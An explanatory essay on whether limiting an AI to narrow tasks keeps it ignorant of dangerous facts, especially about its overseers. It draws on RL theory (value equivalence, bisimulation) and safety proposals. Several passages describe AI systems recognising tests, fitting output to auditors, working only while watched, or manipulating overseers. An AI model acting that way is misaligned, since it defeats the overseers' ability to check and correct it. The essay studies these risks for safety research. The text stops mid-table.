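# Can narrow tasks keep an AI's world model too coarse to hold dangerous knowledge?

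## What is a world model, and what would it mean to keep one coarse?

A world model is whatever in an artificial agent would let someone predict how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. It is coarse when it leaves out differences that really exist, as a subway map leaves out most of the streets. Coarseness usually saves effort, but it might also make an agent safer. An AI given only narrow or short tasks would need to know less, so it might never learn certain dangerous facts, especially facts about its overseers that could help it deceive them.

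Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, described an AI that would not model some chosen part of reality, or would model it only crudely. He thought this would be hard because most facts are linked to many others. For example, an AI meant to predict everything in the world well except the contents of your basement would probably build something that functioned as a basement model without technically being one, because this would improve its other predictions. He allowed that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice. Narrowing the AI's task is a different approach, which gives the AI little use for knowledge about the basement rather than forbidding it to learn.

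### A robot, a machine and an inspector

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *General agents contain world models* with a maintenance robot that can either fix a faulty machine or fetch an engineer. A smaller workshop example is enough to define the terms.

A robot in a workshop looks after one machine, which is either working or broken. An inspector who checks the robot's work is either present or absent. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, so the workshop has four states. At each step the robot chooses one of two *actions*, repair or wait.

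A *transition probability*, written P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. Suppose a repair gets a broken machine working by the next step with probability 0.8, and a broken machine stays broken if the robot waits. A working machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the robot does. At each step, an absent inspector arrives with probability 0.2 and a present one leaves with probability 0.5, regardless of the machine's state or the robot's action.

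A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, given its history and its goal, such as "repair if the machine is broken, otherwise wait." *Reward* is a score for each step. The robot gets 1 for every step that ends with the machine working and loses 0.2 for every repair it attempts. The *value function* gives the total reward to expect from each state onward under a given policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, associates reward with immediate performance and value with long-run performance. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the policy above has a value of about 8.7 starting from a working machine and 8.4 starting from a broken one, whether or not the inspector is in the room.

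Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that they apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can contain a world model implicitly. The theorems need a stricter definition, and Richens and colleagues define a world model as any estimate of the transition probabilities whose error stays below a stated bound.

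Under that definition, the robot does not have to store its estimate as a table. An explicit model is optional in reinforcement learning, and "model-free" methods search for a good policy directly by trial and error. But Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable and general agent contains enough information on its own to approximately reconstruct the transition probabilities. A developer therefore cannot guarantee that an agent is ignorant just by leaving out an explicit world model.

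### A fine model and a coarse one

A fine model of the workshop has a probability for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 numbers. Eight of them describe what happens when the robot repairs a broken machine:

| Before the repair | Working, inspector absent | Working, inspector present | Broken, inspector absent | Broken, inspector present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
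| Broken, inspector absent | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Broken, inspector present | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The coarse model omits the inspector. It has two states and eight numbers. For repairing a broken machine, it gives only a 0.8 probability that the machine works afterwards and a 0.2 probability that it stays broken. Adding the detailed model's two "working" columns gives 0.8 in both rows, so omitting the inspector doesn't change this prediction.

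Bisimulation is the exact test for which details an agent's world model can omit without making its planning worse. According to Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, an agent may treat two states as one if each action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading from either state into each group of merged states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a model that tracks where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but leaves out the wallpaper.

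Whether a model can leave out the inspector depends on the task as much as on the workshop. Suppose the owner pays only for steps that end with the machine working and the inspector present. Repairing a broken machine then earns 0.40 − 0.2 = 0.20 on average if the inspector is present at the start, and 0.16 − 0.2 = −0.04 if not. Waiting earns nothing in either case. A robot that maximizes only its next-step payoff should therefore repair when the inspector is present and wait otherwise, but it can't follow that policy using a model without the inspector. The second condition can also fail. If the inspector hands over tools that make repairs more likely to succeed, the two rows of the table no longer add up to the same chance of a working machine.

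Many omissions are nearly harmless. If the inspector's help raised the success of a repair only from 0.80 to 0.81, a robot could ignore it and lose little. Rosas bounds this loss by showing that the error in the agent's estimated values is at most the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. The bound loosens as the agent looks further ahead, which corresponds to a higher γ. At γ = 0.9, it is ten times the sum of the two errors. Bisimulation is also among the strictest tests available. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes looser ones, such as grouping all states that share a best action. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) introduces another, value equivalence, which requires only that a model give the right planning updates for a chosen set of policies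 and functions.

Dropping a variable from the list of states does not always remove it from the model. If the workshop lights are on only when the inspector is in, a model that tracks the lights still contains information about whether the inspector is in. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty with the basement.

### Breadth, horizon and required success rate

A task can demand more of an agent in three ways. Breadth is the number of different goals the agent must be able to pursue. Horizon is the number of steps over which it must pursue them. The required success rate is how close the agent must come to the best possible performance.

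The robot's breadth is smallest when its only goal is a working machine. Its breadth grows if it is also given the goal "be at work on the machine when the inspector next walks in", because its job then involves the inspector as well as the machine.

Richens and colleagues measure an agent's horizon by goal depth n, the largest number of sub-goals it must achieve in order. "Have the machine working at the next step" has depth one. "Get the machine working, then have it break, then get it working again" has depth three. Depth is only a proxy for time, since a single sub-goal such as "eventually reach this state" may take a thousand steps. If the agent pursues reward instead, the discount factor γ sets its horizon. By the rule of thumb in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ = 0.9 corresponds to roughly ten steps, and an agent with γ = 0 is completely myopic, meaning it pursues only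 its immediate reward.

The third demand also has a number, the failure rate δ. This is the largest fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. No robot can get a broken machine working in one step more than 80% of the time, so a robot that manages 80% has a δ of zero on that goal. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between repairing and waiting manages 40%, half the best possible chance, so its δ is 0.5.

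These demands can vary separately. A chess program has a single goal, a long horizon and a high required success rate, while a system that answers one-line trivia questions has great breadth and almost no horizon. The theorems do not always separate them. The main result of Richens and colleagues assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, so a larger n brings in more goals as well as longer ones. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the number of depth-n goals grows doubly exponentially with n, and obtains a similar result from a much smaller family of goals.

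### What a task forces an agent to know, and what training teaches it

Forced knowledge is what any agent must know to meet given task demands, however its developers trained it. Learned knowledge is what a particular agent knows after its training, which may be far more than those demands require.

When the robot's only job is to keep the machine running and its reward doesn't depend on the inspector, it doesn't need to know anything about the inspector. It doesn't even need to know the figure 0.8, because a robot that contains only the rule "repair if broken, otherwise wait" does as well as any robot can. But if the developers train the robot partly by having it predict the next image from its camera, the inspector will appear in those images. To predict them well, the robot must learn how often the inspector arrives and how long each visit lasts, and it will keep that knowledge when it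 does its job, even though the job doesn't require it.

A proof that every agent competent at some set of tasks must have certain knowledge is therefore stronger than a proof that an agent can succeed without it. If the knowledge is necessary, no training method can produce a competent agent that lacks it. A proof that it is unnecessary shows only that an ignorant agent is possible. Many better-informed agents may do the job equally well, and the proof gives no reason to expect training to produce the ignorant one. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this weaker kind for myopic agents. They construct an agent that is optimal at reaching goals in the very next step, yet whose policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. They also warn that their method of extracting a model from a policy may underestimate what an agent knows, for example when the agent has learned a good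 model but plans badly with it.

The gap is likely to be wide in large language models, which first learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Zhu observes that this text is full of events, actions and their consequences, although nobody designed the objective to teach how environments behave. The text also contains a lot about people, including people who test AI systems.

### The knowledge at stake

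Four kinds of knowledge matter most. The first is how overseers judge work. In the workshop, this includes what the inspector accepts as a good repair and which shortcuts go unnoticed. The second is when overseers check. The third is how the system is trained, including what earns reward and what would lead the developers to change the system. The fourth is hazardous technical knowledge, such as how to break into a computer network.

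The AI literature usually discusses the second and third of these as situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides this into five levels, in which a system recognises that it is an AI, tells tests from real use, understands its own training, reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, and models its own behaviour. The paper places the critical danger at the top two levels, where awareness makes strategic behaviour possible. On that view, the facts at the lower levels are harmless until a system reasons with them, and keeping its model coarse would be a way to withhold the facts that such reasoning needs.

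Current systems already contain, in some form, knowledge of when overseers check. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six language models that anyone can download. They computed a direction in each model's internal activity from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of every model, this direction separated real user conversations from honesty-test questions, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two Olmo models, for which they could examine each stage of training, the separation was already present in the base model, before any training as an assistant. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness, so an overseer who read only the answers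 would usually have missed this internal distinction.

A score of 0.7 is a modest floor, and test questions differ from ordinary chat in style as well as purpose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a related doubt about the whole field, since a model may recognise a public test from memory without understanding its own situation. Memory could still be enough to cause trouble; for example, a robot that has only memorised an inspector's timetable knows when the checks come. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy.

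Hazardous technical facts raise a different worry, because both the AI and its users could do harm with them. Developers already look for them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that check whether a model has particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. A narrow task may offer no protection if the task itself requires such knowledge. For example, an AI that only repairs security flaws in software must know a good deal about how attackers get in.

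## Why might an AI that knows little about people be safer?

To deceive its overseers, an AI mostly needs knowledge about people, such as how the overseers judge work, when they check it and what would lead them to change a system. An AI that understood metals, molecules and mathematics but not people would lack most of this knowledge, and it could still do a lot of useful work.

### The behaviorist genie

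Yudkowsky called a deliberate gap like the one about the basement an epistemic exclusion. An AI able to rewrite itself would soon fill the gap unless its goals gave it no reason to. Even a tiny exclusion is hard to maintain. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was excellent at mathematics but never learned whether 333 is prime. It might have to avoid calculating 333 as 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), and to forget, for this one number, the rule that a number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to nine.

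His practical example was an AI that does not model human minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry from about 2015 on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that may model minds only in ways its designers have approved beforehand. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited orders, as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. According to the entry, "behaviorist" alludes to psychology in B. F. Skinner's day, when scientists lost prestige by discussing what went on inside people's heads.

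The restriction is meant to prevent several dangers. The AI could not easily work out how to manipulate its programmers. It would not simulate people in so much detail that the simulations might suffer, which Bostrom calls mind crime. It would find it harder to redesign itself, because it would not understand its own mind well. It would also not reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Yudkowsky later illustrated this last danger in a list of safety principles for a work of fiction, as he explains in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. The list, which a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, describes an AI that suspects hostile aliens built the box it runs in and fears they will punish it unless it influences its operators in a certain way. An AI that never models other minds would not reason this way.

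Arbital describes two ways to build such an AI. One is an AI, possibly self-modifying, that detects when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and switches to an approved kind of model. It would need a test for whether a computation amounts to a person. The test would have to resist loopholes but still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work. The AI would also have to detect every attempt to model a human or anything humans partly affect. In the workshop, that includes the lights and the tools as well as the inspector. Distant civilisations are easier to leave out, since no visible alien affects anything else the AI has to predict.

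The other design is an AI that cannot improve itself and whose algorithms its designers know, so that people can approve each new subject before the AI studies it. Its weakness is the workload, because the AI might try to start modelling a new aspect of people every second, and somebody would have to check each one by hand.

Yudkowsky's fictional list adds a principle called domaining, under which an AI should learn only what it needs to understand its task and should keep its subjects apart. While working out how to build a tool for moving molecules, it should not also reason about its operators. Domaining resembles limiting an AI's knowledge by narrowing its task, whereas behaviorism bans a subject whatever the task.

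Yudkowsky was interested in the behaviorist genie because it might still achieve something important. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes it as understanding the material world very well, possibly well enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology. It would be given limited orders, such as curing cancer without harming the patients, so it would need only enough power for the job. Such an order is still hard to explain to an AI, but perhaps easier than the whole of human values. Most of the other problems of safe AI would remain, and limiting its knowledge of people would rule out several obvious ways of teaching it what they value.

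In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human preferences, doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety, or that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if overseers could control an AI only until it started thinking about people, something was deeply wrong and would probably cause trouble one way or another. This is a strong argument against relying only on the AI's ignorance of people, but a weaker one against using that ignorance as a margin for error in case another safeguard has an unnoticed flaw.

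### Independent audits

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). A human model, roughly as they use the term, is any part of an AI's knowledge that predicts how people think, judge or act. Human models capture the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available, which Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish from what people would want on reflection.

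Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from a stranger one. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether to run the AI on the real city now depends partly on whether it models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If it does, it may have fitted the design to the auditors' judgement at the passengers' expense.

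As an invented example, suppose that half of the AI's designs are good and that auditors approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about auditors, they might approve only 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the AI has learned what auditors like, they might approve 80% of the bad ones. The probability then falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, so developers learn almost nothing about whether a design is good from its approval.

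An AI with a good model of people might also learn that they hate being fooled, and avoid fooling them. But then the developers depend on the AI having learned this preference correctly, which is one of the things they wanted the audit to check.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a mild real case of a model winning approval partly because of its labellers' habits. OpenAI researchers trained a network on up to 60,000 human judgements to predict which summaries people would prefer, then trained a language model to score highly with that network. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for online posts and 84% of the time for news articles. But the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for the posts and 98% of the time for the articles. The researchers had told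 the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying, and they noted that labellers who mainly checked for copying could work quickly. The copied summaries were usually accurate, so the model was not misleading anyone about the facts. Still, asking more labellers of the same kind would not have exposed the influence of their habits.

An AI without human models does not fully escape the problem. When developers find a flawed design, they will probably reject it and try a changed version. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the developers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when the developers step in, whereas an AI that models people can fit its output to them at every step of its own search. They compare such an AI to a student who practises on past papers, whose exam score increasingly reflects skill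 at exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

Christiano (2021) considered a related use of ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. For an AI trained to answer questions, predicting what a human would say may be easier to learn than answering honestly. Hiding some facts about humans and the training process from the AI might make prediction harder to learn than honest answering.

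### When something goes wrong in the code

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument assumes that developers have a correct theory of safe AI but make a mistake in implementing it. An AI's behaviour depends on what it knows, and a bug changes that dependence in unplanned ways. Since the developers may accidentally build a design similar to the one they intended, Kumar and Garrabrant want all such designs to be safe too. Misbehaviour seems more dangerous to them when it draws on knowledge of human preferences.

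A bug might, for example, reverse an AI's goal. An AI whose goal concerns abstract puzzles would merely become bad at puzzles, but one whose goal concerns human preferences would pursue what people least want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a small version of this in the same project, when the OpenAI researchers were training a model to continue texts in a positive tone. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term, which kept the text fluent. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

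Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* extends the same reasoning to outcomes worse than human extinction. If V is everything humans value, an AI that maximises V is only one sign away from an AI that maximises −V, which could produce such outcomes. Designers could add a decoy by telling the AI that the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string appearing on paper, so that an AI with a flipped sign would just print the string. But a self-modifying AI would have reason to delete the decoy, since nothing else makes anyone want to print the string. The article instead recommends leaving the AI without a complete description of V, and especially without the parts that identify fates worse than death. One reader doubted that this is possible, because learning what people value mostly means comparing it with what they don't.

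The same knowledge creates a risk of threats. If an AI cares about satisfying human values and its defences are inadequate, someone who wants to control it can threaten to do whatever is worst by those values.

An AI could manipulate people even without a reversed goal. It might try to break into a secure system, hide its activities or mislead its overseers. A good model of human psychology makes each of these much easier, because the AI can use it to infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that, in the space of possible designs, an AI that models humans is very close to one that manipulates them. They also mention the risk of mind crime, and the risk that an AI built to predict people will develop parts that behave like agents with their own goals. They think human modelling raises the second risk only slightly.

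### Telling honest from manipulative thinking

Garrabrant later changed his account of what "close" means here. In a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, he said his main concern was now that overseers who look inside an AI could not tell whether it was modeling people in order to manipulate them. He still saw a risk that an AI which models people might suddenly begin to manipulate them, but this was no longer his main concern. He suggested that with perhaps twenty years of work, people might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing manipulative from legitimate thinking about humans. The practical rule would therefore be to forbid the AI from thinking about people at all, because overseers might be able to enforce that.

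Keeping an AI from thinking about people would require a way to detect such thoughts, which doesn't exist yet. Garrabrant compared it to a method for making credit scores fairer, in which developers check whether they can read an applicant's race from the last layer of a network and train the network until they can't. Detecting thoughts about people would have to work much better than that. A ban on thinking about people might also be too narrow. An audience member pointed out that an AI that understood agents in general could attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents is already worrying, though less so than reasoning about people, and was unsure whether a powerful AI could do without it.

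Shah accepted that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. His main objection was that avoiding human models also means giving up human oversight of how the system reasons, because people who correct an AI's reasoning, and not only its results, unavoidably give it information about themselves. Without that correction, the AI may reach the right answers by a process that nobody understands or would approve of. Shah expected oversight to improve safety more than keeping the AI ignorant of people would.

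He also thought the protection would weaken as systems became more capable. A somewhat superhuman AI that knew nothing about people would probably fail if it turned on them. A far more capable one with goals of its own might want more resources, study the world to get them, quickly learn about people and then turn on them successfully. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to use such systems forever.

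On oversight, Garrabrant answered that one approach risks an AI that reasons in an alien way, and the other risks an AI whose manipulation overseers can't recognise. He did not claim to know which is worse. He was not satisfied with either approach, so he wanted researchers to work on both, and far fewer were working on AI without human models. Shah still thought that approach much less likely to succeed, but he favoured steering AI towards jobs such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers could do this without a detector, and he thought that the task, more than the source of the feedback, determines how much an AI models people.

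### An oracle with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes removing a much smaller piece of knowledge, the AI's concept of "me". Byrnes called the proposal preliminary brainstorming. The AI would learn to predict missing pieces of data from the whole internet, so it would know a great deal about people. If the AI ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that it was that project.

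Because the oracle would not know that it had users, people would question it indirectly. To find a cure for cancer, they would have a program search its world model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, and then read off the treatment. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it exists would have no reason to deceive anyone or preserve itself. But he noted that a scenario might leave out the detail that the cure starts a plague, so users would need to ask follow-up questions. Once newspapers had reported the first cure, the oracle might also predict that the next one would come from the famous oracle in Mexico, and would then have to guess what that oracle would say. To avoid this, Byrnes proposed asking only for cures discovered by people without access to any AI oracle.

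Building such an oracle is the harder problem. One commenter agreed that it would probably be safe but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would lack a self-concept, since knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. Byrnes conceded that one of his examples, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, might not be self-unaware after all. Another commenter doubted that developers could remove every trace of the system from its data. This commenter's former employer had anonymised customer records to the European legal standard and could still narrow each customer down to about three people. Byrnes replied that he would leave the data alone and instead block the system's access to its own internal workings, which he considered a problem of hardware and software security. But Heidari and colleagues found a distinction between real users and tests even in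 base models. This shows that a model can acquire knowledge relevant to its own situation without any view of its own workings, although the distinction is not yet a concept of "me".

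## How much can an agent with a single job afford not to know?

Unlike a ban on modelling people, a narrow task can keep knowledge out of an AI's world model only by making it unnecessary. The mathematics of planning shows how much of its world model an agent needs for one job. In the workshop, a robot rewarded only for a working machine can plan perfectly even if two-thirds of the numbers in its model are wrong, including all those about the inspector.

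### The Bellman operator

To plan, an agent repeats one calculation many times. It starts with a guess v(s) at the total reward to expect from each state s. For every state, it then takes the reward it expects from the next step under a policy π and adds the discounted guess for wherever that step leads. This gives a new guess, closer to the policy's true value function. The rule that turns the old guess into the new one is the policy's Bellman operator, written T_π:

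T_π v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for that choice.

We can evaluate the policy "repair if the machine is broken, otherwise wait", with γ = 0.9, by starting from a guess of zero for every state. The first update gives 0.9 for a working machine, which keeps working with probability 0.9, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for a broken one. The second gives about 1.68 and 1.36. Further updates approach the policy's true values, 8.7 and 8.4.

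The transition probabilities affect this calculation only through the last sum, which is the average of v over the possible next states. If two models give the same average, the robot's update is the same with either one.

### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. It uses a set Π of policies and a set V of functions that each assign a number to every state. Two models are value equivalent for those sets if their Bellman operators, T_π and T̃_π, give T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V.

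For example, let v be 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is broken. Suppose a false model has the inspector present 99% of the time, whatever happened before. If the robot repairs a broken machine while the inspector is away, the true model gives an average v of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. The false model gives 0.008 + 0.792, which is also 0.8. The two models give very different predictions about the inspector, but they are equivalent for this function.

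Adding a policy or a function can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, because each addition is one more condition a model must meet. The true model meets every condition, so it always stays in the set. Some additions change nothing. For example, the function that is 1 when the machine is broken equals one minus the function above, so any model that averages either function correctly also averages the other correctly. Similarly, once "always repair" and "always wait" are included, adding another policy changes nothing, because every policy is a mixture of repairing and waiting in each state.

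The set contains only the true model once the policies cover every action in every state and the functions can be combined to make any function. One such function is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, and its average over the next states is the probability of reaching that state. For example, suppose v is 1 only when the machine works and the inspector is present. If the robot repairs a broken machine while the inspector is away, the update gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.744. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.6 and dividing by 0.9 recovers the transition probability, 0.16. A model that gets all such updates right must therefore have the right transition probabilities. If the agent can't represent the true model, it can't represent any model in the set.

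### Counting the free numbers

Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the set shrinks. If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, then

dim ≤ |S| (|S||A| − mk)

The dimension, dim, is the number of transition probabilities that can still vary independently. There are m ≤ |A| independent policies and k ≤ |S| independent functions. The formula treats the expected rewards as already known.

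To apply the bound to the workshop, suppose that a broken machine, which until now never restarted by itself, does so with probability 0.01 whenever the robot waits. No transition probability is then exactly 0 or 1. This matters because a probability of 0 can't go any lower, which could exclude some models for reasons unrelated to the task. With this change, the bound gives the exact count when the policies cover both actions and the constant function is among the k.

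The 32 probabilities in the workshop's fine model fall into eight groups of four, one for each combination of state and action. Each group must add up to 1, so the fourth probability follows from the other three, which leaves 24 free numbers. With both actions covered, m = 2 and the bound becomes 4 × (8 − 2k).

The first function to count is the constant function, which is 1 in every state. Its average is 1 in any model whose probabilities add up correctly, so it excludes nothing. With k = 1 the bound is 24, which is the number of free numbers before the robot has any task. Each further independent function removes eight, one for each combination of state and action:

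| Function added | What it fixes for each state and action | Free numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every state | Nothing new | 24 |
| 1 if the machine works | Chance that the machine works next | 16 |
| 1 if the inspector is present | Chance that the inspector is present next | 8 |
| 1 if the machine works and the inspector is present | Chance of both together | 0 |

Three non-constant functions are therefore enough to determine the whole model, but what they depend on matters more than how many there are. Every function that depends only on the machine is a combination of the first two in the table. A robot could handle a million such functions and still leave 16 numbers free, which describe how the inspector comes and goes and any connection between the inspector and the machine. A single function that depends on the inspector would remove eight of them.

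Leaving out actions also allows errors in the model. If the robot evaluates only one policy, even a complete set of functions leaves 12 numbers undetermined. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, these numbers are the outcome probabilities for the actions it never takes.

Coarseness of this kind can improve performance. Grimm and colleagues limited how complex their models could be, then trained some to produce correct Bellman updates and others, by maximum likelihood, to predict the next state. The models trained on updates led to better policies in a grid of four rooms, a simple game of catch and a pole-balancing task. In the first two, the advantage was greatest when the limits were tight. A model trained to predict everything uses some of its limited capacity on details that don't matter to the task. Grimm and colleagues proved that such a model may get the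 task wrong even when another model of the same size could get it exactly right.

### One reward and every policy

To use value equivalence, a designer must choose in advance which functions the model has to update correctly. A single job makes this choice easier because it has one reward, so each policy has exactly one value function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the real environment. The model's update for any other function may be wrong.

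Several models can give the correct values for every possible policy. Suppose a light alternates between on and off, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with it on. The agent can only watch, so there is just one policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is about 5.26 when the light is on and 4.74 when it is off. In a false model, the light might never change, and the reward per step might be 0.526 if it is on and 0.474 if it is off. This model gives the same values but gets every transition wrong.

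All such models still lead to the best possible decisions, because if every policy has the same value in the model as in reality, the policy that looks best in the model is the best in reality. A designer only needs to check deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, because at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. The designer can't safely skip any of these without knowing more about the environment. The skipped policy might be the only best one, and the model could then undervalue it, so that the agent would choose a worse one.

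Grimm and colleagues trained a model of the four-room grid to be properly value equivalent, then followed the best policy through it. The model contained many diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow, but these errors balanced out in the values. Grimm and colleagues also examined MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and Atari games using a model trained on rewards and values. Under a mild assumption, this training also reduces the error in the value of the policy MuZero is currently following, but this is far from covering every deterministic policy. When they extended the training to some of MuZero's past policies, its typical score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

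### Policies that react to the inspector

An inspector who affects neither the machine nor the pay seems to be what *Proper Value Equivalence* calls a superfluous feature, such as the background of an image. Suppose a state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy under consideration depends only on x. Grimm and colleagues proved that the properly equivalent models then include false ones, by constructing a model that gets x right but always moves y to the same setting. In the workshop, x is the machine and y is the inspector, and the false model might have the inspector present at every later step.

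But the inspector meets this condition only if the policies ignore the inspector too. For example, a robot might repair a broken machine only when the inspector is watching. Its reward depends only on the machine and the repairs, but its behaviour depends on the inspector. Starting from a broken machine, this policy has a value of about 6.8 if the inspector is present and 4.5 if not. To calculate these values correctly, a model must include how often the inspector comes and how long each visit lasts. The same problem arises with the background of an image if the agent may choose its actions based on the wallpaper's colour.

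The workshop robot has 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies, and for any given state and action, eight of them take that action in that state. The value functions of those eight, together with the constant function, can be combined to make any function of the four states. A model that gives the right values for all 16 policies must therefore have all 24 numbers right, including the inspector's habits. Only four of the policies ignore the inspector. Getting the values right for just those four fixes eight numbers and leaves the other 16 free.

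The robot loses nothing by considering only those four. The proof works backwards from the end of a job with a fixed number of steps. After the last step there is no more reward to earn, so the inspector doesn't affect the value. Now suppose the inspector doesn't affect the value from some step onward. One step earlier, the value of each action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. The reward and the chance that the machine will work next depend only on the machine and the action. The inspector therefore doesn't affect the value of any action at this step either, and the robot can choose the best one by looking only at the machine. Repeating the argument covers the whole job. It also works for a job without end, because the discounted values are the limit of the same calculation.

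The robot doesn't even need to be told to ignore the inspector. Suppose its model has the eight machine probabilities right and the other 16 numbers wrong, and it searches through all 16 policies. The argument still applies inside this false model, because the inspector has no effect there on the machine or the reward. The robot may misjudge the policy of working only while watched, but it will never rate that policy above the best one. Proper equivalence for every policy is therefore sufficient for good planning, but a much weaker condition is enough here. The argument would still hold if the inspector came more often when the machine was broken, but not if the inspector affected the machine or the reward.

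Even the robot's estimates of the eight machine probabilities can be rough. If it has everything else right, it will repair a broken machine whenever it believes a repair succeeds more than about 5% of the time. An estimate of 10% or 99% would therefore lead to the same behaviour as the true figure of 80%.

### How much experience one job takes

Other research measures how much experience an agent needs to learn. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) compared an agent that knows its job from the start with one that doesn't. The second agent first explores an environment without rewards. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must find a policy for it without collecting more data.

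Suppose an environment has S states and A actions, and each agent must come within ε of the best possible total reward. Ignoring the dependence on episode length, an agent with a known job needs about SA/ε² episodes, and an agent that must be ready for any job needs about S²A/ε². Preparing for every job therefore takes S times as much experience, which is four times as much in the workshop and a million times as much in an environment with a million states.

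The proof that this extra experience is unavoidable starts from a single state in which each action can lead to many others, with nearly equal probabilities. If the agent knows the rewards at those destinations, it only has to estimate each action's average reward. If the rewards could be anything, some choice of them will turn almost any small error in the probabilities into a bad decision, so the agent must learn the whole list of probabilities. Jin and colleagues then placed many copies of this state in one environment and chose rewards that force the agent to visit any given copy and act well there. The agent must therefore learn the list for every copy, which adds the factor of S. This matches the table above, where one function fixes one number for each state and action, and a full set of functions fixes them all.

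Later work has sharpened these figures and filled in the cases between one job and every job. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved a tight lower limit for an agent that must be ready for any reward, in environments whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with a list of M jobs that it knows in advance. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, considered d objectives, such as speed and comfort in a self-driving car, that each customer may weigh differently. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, apart from log M:

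| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes that suffice |
|---|---|
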